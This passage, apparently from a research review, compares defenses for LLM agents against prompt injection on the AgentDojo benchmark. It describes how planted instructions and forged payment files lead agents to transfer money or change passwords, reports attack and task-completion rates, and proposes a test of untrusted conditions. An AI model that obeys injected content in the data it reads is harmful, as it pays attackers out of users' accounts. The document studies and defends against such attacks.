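### Who authorized the exception

Garby and colleagues acknowledge that nothing stops an overly permissive planner from endorsing freely. Limiting endorsements to a short list of answers can't always prevent this. Their banking agent endorses account numbers and amounts that it finds in files, because users ask it to pay the bills described there. The wrapper for short lists would reject these endorsements, which the agent needs most.

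They justify such endorsements by delegation. A user who says "pay the bill in this file" has decided to trust the file for that purpose, and the endorsement only records that decision. In both attacks that succeeded in their tests, the user told the agent to pay as a text file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent did what the user had asked, and without endorsement the policy would have blocked the payment.

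Delegation is a good argument for endorsing data when the user names the source, as in "If the supplier's email says the goods have shipped, pay invoice 4411". If the user instead says "pay invoice 4411 once the goods have shipped", a planner that has access to email but not to the warehouse database might write the same plan with the same endorsement. In that case the planner, not the user, has decided to rely on the supplier's email. Because the two plans are identical, no check of the plan alone can distinguish these cases. A check would have to compare the plan with the user's words, which requires interpretation.

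How serious this is depends on whether the planner deserves trust. FIDES and Prudentia assume that it does, as long as it has read only trusted text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues instead that the model should be treated as untrusted, and that software outside it must enforce a policy set by an authorized user, administrator or developer. On this view, a planner may propose an endorsement but can't authorize one. LLMbda meets this standard for plans without endorsements, because the checks in its tools apply even to a plan from a fully compromised model. Each `endorse` that the planner is allowed to write for itself weakens that protection.

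One could combine the methods by having the agent show the user each endorsement in the plan before the plan runs. For the invoice, the prompt might be "To decide whether to pay 2,400 euros, I will rely on the supplier's email. Is that all right?" Nobody has opened the email yet, so its text can't mislead the user, who is judging the source rather than one message. The user can tell the agent to ask the warehouse instead. But the user also can't notice anything odd in the email, such as a delivery date in the future. A prompt after the agent opens the email would let the user notice such things, but it would also let the email's author influence what the user reads.

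## Measured protection and lost tasks

Most measurements of these agents come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Edoardo Debenedetti, Jie Zhang and colleagues released in 2024. It contains 97 user tasks in four simulated settings, called suites: 40 in an office workspace, 21 in the chat service Slack, 20 in travel booking and 16 in a bank account. Each suite also has several attacker goals, such as moving the user's money to another account. AgentDojo plants instructions to pursue these goals, one at a time, in the data the agent will read. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same suite gives 949 pairs in version 1.2.2.

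After each run, a program checks the agent's answer and the final state of the simulated world. It scores separately whether the agent did what the user asked and whether it did what the attacker wanted. But Girrens and Wang found five banking tasks that pass the check before the agent has done anything, so an agent that refuses to act gets credit for them. Costa and colleagues also found attacks that the program counted as successful even though a policy had blocked the tool call.

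Every attack in AgentDojo is a planted instruction. None consists only of a false statement, such as a report that the goods for invoice 4411 have shipped.

### SPA with and without label checks

Girrens and Wang ran SPA on the whole benchmark, using GPT-5.4-nano as both the planner and the quarantined model. Each configuration had 97 runs without an attack and 949 with one. The planted text named the exact tool calls the attacker wanted. Turning on the label checks cut the attack success rate from 0.4 percent to zero, and the task completion rate in runs without an attack from 53.0 to 29.0 percent.

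Those averages weight each suite by its number of attacks, so the workspace suite makes up 59 percent of the result. When every task counts equally, SPA completed 51 of the 97 tasks without checks and 27 with them. The net loss was 10 tasks in the workspace suite, 7 in travel, 6 in Slack and 1 in banking. The banking loss may be so small because of the five tasks that pass when nothing happens, since a rejected plan leaves the account unchanged.

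About 81 percent of the plans ran without checks, and about 37 percent ran with them. The checks rejected about 53 percent. Many of the rejected plans would have failed anyway, so the checks reduced completed tasks by less than they reduced plans that ran. Girrens and Wang report that the checks typically rejected a plan because it passed an untrusted argument, such as a value from another tool's output, to a tool that requires trusted input. They don't separately count plans that failed because of a branch.

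Without the checks, the fixed plan alone stopped all but 4 of the 949 attacks. All four were on banking task 12, in which the user tells the agent to follow the instructions in a file. Three transferred money and one changed the account password. SPA's interpreter can't add steps to a plan, so the planner must have written a call to the password tool before the agent opened the file, much like the plan with one branch for every tool. To that extent, the file selected the action. But the injected text also reached the tools' arguments, so checking the arguments alone would probably have stopped these attacks too.

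In SPA's other mode, the planner invents abstract tools without seeing the installed ones. No attack succeeded in this mode, with or without checks, but that is weak evidence of security. About three quarters of the runs ended when the software failed to match the invented tools to real ones, so the agent had few chances to do harm. Task completion was 14.1 percent without checks and 6.7 percent with them.

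Girrens and Wang also split every task into two to five successive requests, so that later requests depend on stored results. In this version the checks reduced task completion from 62.5 to 35.3 percent, and successful attacks from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. The remaining attacks counted as successful were two travel runs in which SPA had rejected the plan. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that this is a weak test of delayed attacks, because AgentDojo's attacks weren't designed to lie dormant in an agent's memory.

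### RANDORI and CaMeL on the banking suite

Garby and colleagues built RANDORI in LLMbda. The agent practices on artificial data and may write endorsements into its final plan. They tested it on the banking suite, where 16 tasks and 9 attacker goals make 144 pairs. With three repetitions, each configuration had 48 runs without an attack and 432 with one. RANDORI's label checks were always on. For comparison, they reran CaMeL on two of the three models, with its policy checks off and on.

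| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RANDORI | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 65.0% | 2 of 432 |
| RANDORI | Qwen3.7-plus | 36 of 48 | 63.4% | 0 of 432 |
| RANDORI | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 59.5% | 0 of 432 |
| RANDORI, no endorsement | Qwen3.7-plus | 30 of 48 | 60.2% | 0 of 432 |
| RANDORI, no endorsement | MiMo-v2.5 | 26 of 48 | 56.2% | 0 of 432 |
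| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 71.1% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 72.2% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 30.0% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 41.5% | 0 of 357 |

Many of CaMeL's attacked runs never finished, and its figures under attack cover only those that did.

Without endorsement, RANDORI succeeded in six fewer runs with Qwen3.7-plus and five fewer with MiMo-v2.5. With so few tasks, differences of this size could easily be chance. The 95 percent interval around RANDORI's 75 percent with Qwen3.7-plus extends 20 points on either side. A better reason to believe the effect is real is that tasks 0, 2 and 12 involve reading a file and then doing something that requires trusted data, which the rules make impossible without endorsement. Even with endorsement, RANDORI often failed tasks 2 and 12.

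Garby and colleagues conclude that RANDORI achieves near-perfect security while completing about as many tasks as CaMeL does with its policies off, and roughly twice as many as CaMeL does with them on. The second comparison is tilted in RANDORI's favor because they deliberately gave its tools looser policies than CaMeL's. For example, RANDORI's payment tool requires a trusted recipient but accepts an untrusted amount if the recipient may read it. Some of the difference between CaMeL's 18 completed runs and RANDORI's 36 may therefore come from the agents' policies rather than their designs.

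Their most useful contribution to interpreting such results is a split of the 144 pairs. In 97 of them, the attack needs a tool call or file that a plan for the user's task would never include. (The benchmark also has 97 tasks, but this is a coincidence.) Planning before reading untrusted data is generally enough to defeat these attacks, and labels add nothing, so a system can resist about two thirds of the banking attacks without them. In the other 47 pairs, a normal plan could contain the calls that the attacker needs.

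Even the 47 harder pairs produced few successful attacks for the policies to block. With its policies off, CaMeL resisted the attack in all 141 runs on these pairs with GPT-5.2 and in 138 of 141 with MiMo-v2.5. Its other two failures came from the plan with one branch for every tool. Turning on the policies blocked all five successful attacks and reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half.

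### Paying as a file instructs

Garby and colleagues report that attacks succeeded against RANDORI in two of 1,296 attacked runs. Both successes were repetitions of the same pair, in which the attacker replaces the payment file that the user told the agent to follow. Each model attempted each pair only three times, so with GPT-5.2 this attack worked in two of three attempts, far above the overall rate.

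Suppose the genuine file is a bill for 98 euros payable to the electricity company, and the forged one is identical except that it names the attacker as payee. Both files are stored in the same place, so both have the label U. The planner writes its plan before opening either file, so the plan is also the same. If the plan endorses the file's contents, the payee becomes trusted and the payment goes through in both cases. Otherwise, the check blocks both payments, and the electricity bill stays unpaid. A check that uses only the labels and the plan can't distinguish the two files, because its inputs are identical.

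To distinguish the files, the agent needs a difference between them that the attacker can't forge. It could compare the payee with a ledger of known suppliers, or require the electricity company's digital signature. With a signature, labels can distinguish the files again, because a label can record who signed the bill instead of where the file was stored.

Garby and colleagues call the attack semantic and outside the scope of information-flow defenses. They note that CaMeL's developers saw one attack of the same kind succeed and also placed it outside their threat model. That is a reasonable limit on what a label check guarantees, but a company choosing an agent still has to count the payment as a loss.

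Garby and colleagues also say that refusing to endorse blocks the attack. This follows from the rules, but they didn't measure it in their experiment, because they ran the version without endorsement only on the two models that had resisted the attack anyway.

In this attack the forged file supplies the payee, so it corrupts an argument. The same reasoning applies to invoice 4411, though, because true and false shipping reports also have the same label. Requiring the supplier's signature wouldn't help there, because the supplier can sign a false report.

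### FIDES on older models

In 2025, Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with an ordinary agent loop that reads all tool results directly. They used GPT-4o and o1, which newer models have long since overtaken. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary loop and 21 against FIDES. With checks on, none succeeded against either. These counts exclude cases that the researchers inspected by hand and judged to be scoring errors or actions the policy allowed.

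The zeros were close to guaranteed, because the labels marked every field that an attack used as untrusted. The cost in lost tasks was harder to predict. These are the percentages of tasks completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop, checks off | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary loop, checks on | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
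| FIDES, checks off | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, checks on | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four suites, the checks lowered the ordinary loop's score by 42 points and FIDES's by 11. Without the checks, however, FIDES scored 24 points below the ordinary loop, because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables that hide untrusted text. With o1, that gap shrank to about 6 points, and with the checks on, FIDES beat the ordinary loop by about 16.

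The Travel suite is the exception with GPT-4o. Many of its tools are allowed to run in an untrusted context as long as no secret leaks, so hiding text helps little and still confuses the model. FIDES's task completion rate in that suite rose from 41 to 68 percent with o1.

The policy is supposed to stop some of the tasks that were lost. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, but once FIDES has read the file, the policy blocks it from scheduling a payment. A tally of completed tasks counts this as a failure, just like an incorrect tool call.

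### Assuming the model has been fooled

*Language-Based Agent Control* presents ELBA, an agent that writes programs in Haskell. It compares ELBA with CaMeL on the 21 Slack tasks, using Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. With policies on, ELBA completed 8 to 10 tasks, depending on the model, and CaMeL completed 4 to 6. With policies off, ELBA completed 14 to 18 and CaMeL 13 to 17. ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL, mainly because it calls the model again after reading data.

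No attack succeeded against either agent with any of the four models, even with the policies off, because the models did not follow any of the standard injections. This part of the experiment therefore measured only the tasks lost to the policies and could not show whether the policies prevent attacks.

A further experiment assumes that the injection has worked. In ELBA, subagents read all the incoming data. The experimenters changed the software so that a subagent whose input contained the attack's opening word received the input alone as its prompt, without its real task. The subagent then simply carried out the attacker's instructions. Each row below covers 735 runs, seven for each of the 105 pairs of task and attack:

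| Model | Successful attacks, policies off | Successful attacks, policies on | Tasks completed, policies off | Tasks completed, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 310 | 0 | 523 | 351 |
| Opus 4.8 | 275 | 0 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT-5.4 | 114 | 0 | 558 | 338 |
| Sonnet 5 | 195 | 0 | 494 | 294 |

The zeros exclude 29 runs in which AgentDojo counted a visit to a fixed web address as a successful attack. The experimenters reviewed all 29 and found no policy violations.

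This is much better evidence for label checks than the standard test, because it doesn't depend on how easily a particular model is fooled. With the policies off, up to 42 percent of the attacks succeeded. The policies stopped all of them, but also prevented ELBA from completing between about a third and 44 percent of the tasks it otherwise completed. Both figures still concern subagents that obey planted instructions.

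The same paper has a smaller experiment in which every important argument is trusted. In each of 100 tasks, an agent had to compile a bibliography on a computer science topic. Haskell's types allowed ELBA to write only records that came from a trusted database. It produced no false citations among 925, whereas an ordinary agent with web search produced 19 among 1,002. The types guarantee that each record is genuine, but they don't restrict what may influence the agent's choice of records. The experiment didn't measure whether anyone could steer that choice.

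### How much of this concerns selection

Girrens and Wang count only 9 of the 97 tasks as ones where a condition controls a later action. The percentages from Costa and colleagues work out to 20 data-dependent tasks, but these include tasks where a file or message states what to do, and in those the untrusted data usually supplies the arguments as well.

The banking task that calls for a new password after a suspicious transaction is similar to the invoice example. But no attack on it makes a transaction look suspicious, and the amounts the model relied on in the FIDES test counted as trusted. The branch-steering experiments attacked conditions directly, but they had no label checks and their click positions were untrusted.

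On the protection side, then, these benchmarks contain no measured case in which tracking branches stopped an attack that tracking arguments would have missed.

The number of tasks lost to tracking branches is also uncertain, and 9 may be an underestimate. A plan can contain conditions that the task doesn't require. For example, SPA's instructions to its planner recommend that when the quarantined model looks for something that may be missing, the plan check whether it was found before using the details. If the model searched untrusted text, everything inside that branch runs under an untrusted program-counter label. The same is true of everything inside a loop over an untrusted list.

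SPA checks a plan before running it, so Girrens and Wang could measure how many plans it rejects only because of implicit flows without calling a model again. They would recheck the rejected plans with the program-counter label fixed at T. If a plan now passes, it was rejected only because of a branch or loop. Plans that fail again have an untrusted argument, and even a policy that ignored implicit flows would reject them.

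### Comparisons to avoid

With checks on, RANDORI completed 75 percent of tasks with GPT-5.2, FIDES completed 50 percent with GPT-4o, and SPA completed 29 percent. These figures can't meaningfully rank the systems, because each used a different model and the tests differed. RANDORI ran only on banking, where five tasks can pass with no action, while the other two ran on all four suites. FIDES's figure is an average of the suite results, while SPA's gives more weight to the suites with more attacks.

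Even with the same tasks and models, the numbers would depend on the labels and policies, and each group wrote its own. An agent whose payment tool accepts untrusted amounts will finish more tasks than one whose tool refuses them. The autonomy study of FIDES and Prudentia also used a different measure, because it let a person approve a refused call instead of counting the task as lost.

Figures quoted from another paper also need checking. Garby and colleagues report that the Haskell agent of *Language-Based Agent Control* completed 15 Slack tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on. *Language-Based Agent Control* currently lists results for four models, and none matches that pair of numbers.

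The most reliable comparisons are between two settings of one system, with the same model, tasks and policies. Examples are SPA with and without its checks, and ELBA with its subagents forced to obey. CaMeL's banking results come close to this standard, apart from the runs that didn't finish.

### A test that would isolate selection

A test of whether untrusted data can select which trusted action runs needs trusted arguments, an untrusted condition and outcomes with unequal stakes. Invoice 4411 can serve as the model if the software passes the payee and amount from the ledger to the payment tool by reference, so that both keep their T labels.

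Each case would have two emails, identical except that one reports that the goods have shipped and the other reports a delay. In both versions, the goods are actually still in the supplier's warehouse. Neither email contains an instruction. If the agent pays after one email and withholds payment after the other, the email has selected the action. The experimenter could also replace the quarantined model's answer with a preset "yes" or "no", so that the result doesn't depend on how well that model reads.

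Each system would run in at least three configurations:

- checking arguments only
- checking arguments and the program-counter label
- checking both, with endorsement allowed

The first two differ only in whether they track branches, so any difference in their results is the effect of that tracking. A control version would take the shipping status from the buyer's own warehouse records. Checks on both should let that payment through when the records show a delivery. If an agent still refuses it, the agent is losing the task for some other reason.

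Scores should be in euros as well as percentages. Suppose there are 100 invoices for 2,400 euros each, with 95 true reports of shipment and 5 false ones. An agent that checks only arguments pays them all and loses 12,000 euros. A strict agent pays none, so 95 honest suppliers get their money late. If each late payment costs the company 20 euros in fees, the strict agent's mistakes cost 1,900 euros. At 200 euros they cost 19,000, which is more than the agent that checks only arguments loses. The break-even point is about 126 euros per late payment. At either fee, the share of successful attacks is 100 percent for the agent that checks only arguments and zero for the strict agent.

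Further cases could let the email determine how many times the agent pays a courier, or which of two invoices it pays first from an account that can't cover both. Others could vary the user's wording. If the user says only "once the goods have shipped", and the agent can use both the mailbox and the warehouse database, the test can count how often the planner endorses the email when it could have queried the database.

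The score shouldn't assume that 5 percent of reports are false, because suppliers may lie more often once they learn that an email is enough to get them paid. Reporting the loss per false email and the cost per delayed honest payment separately would let each company use its own rate.
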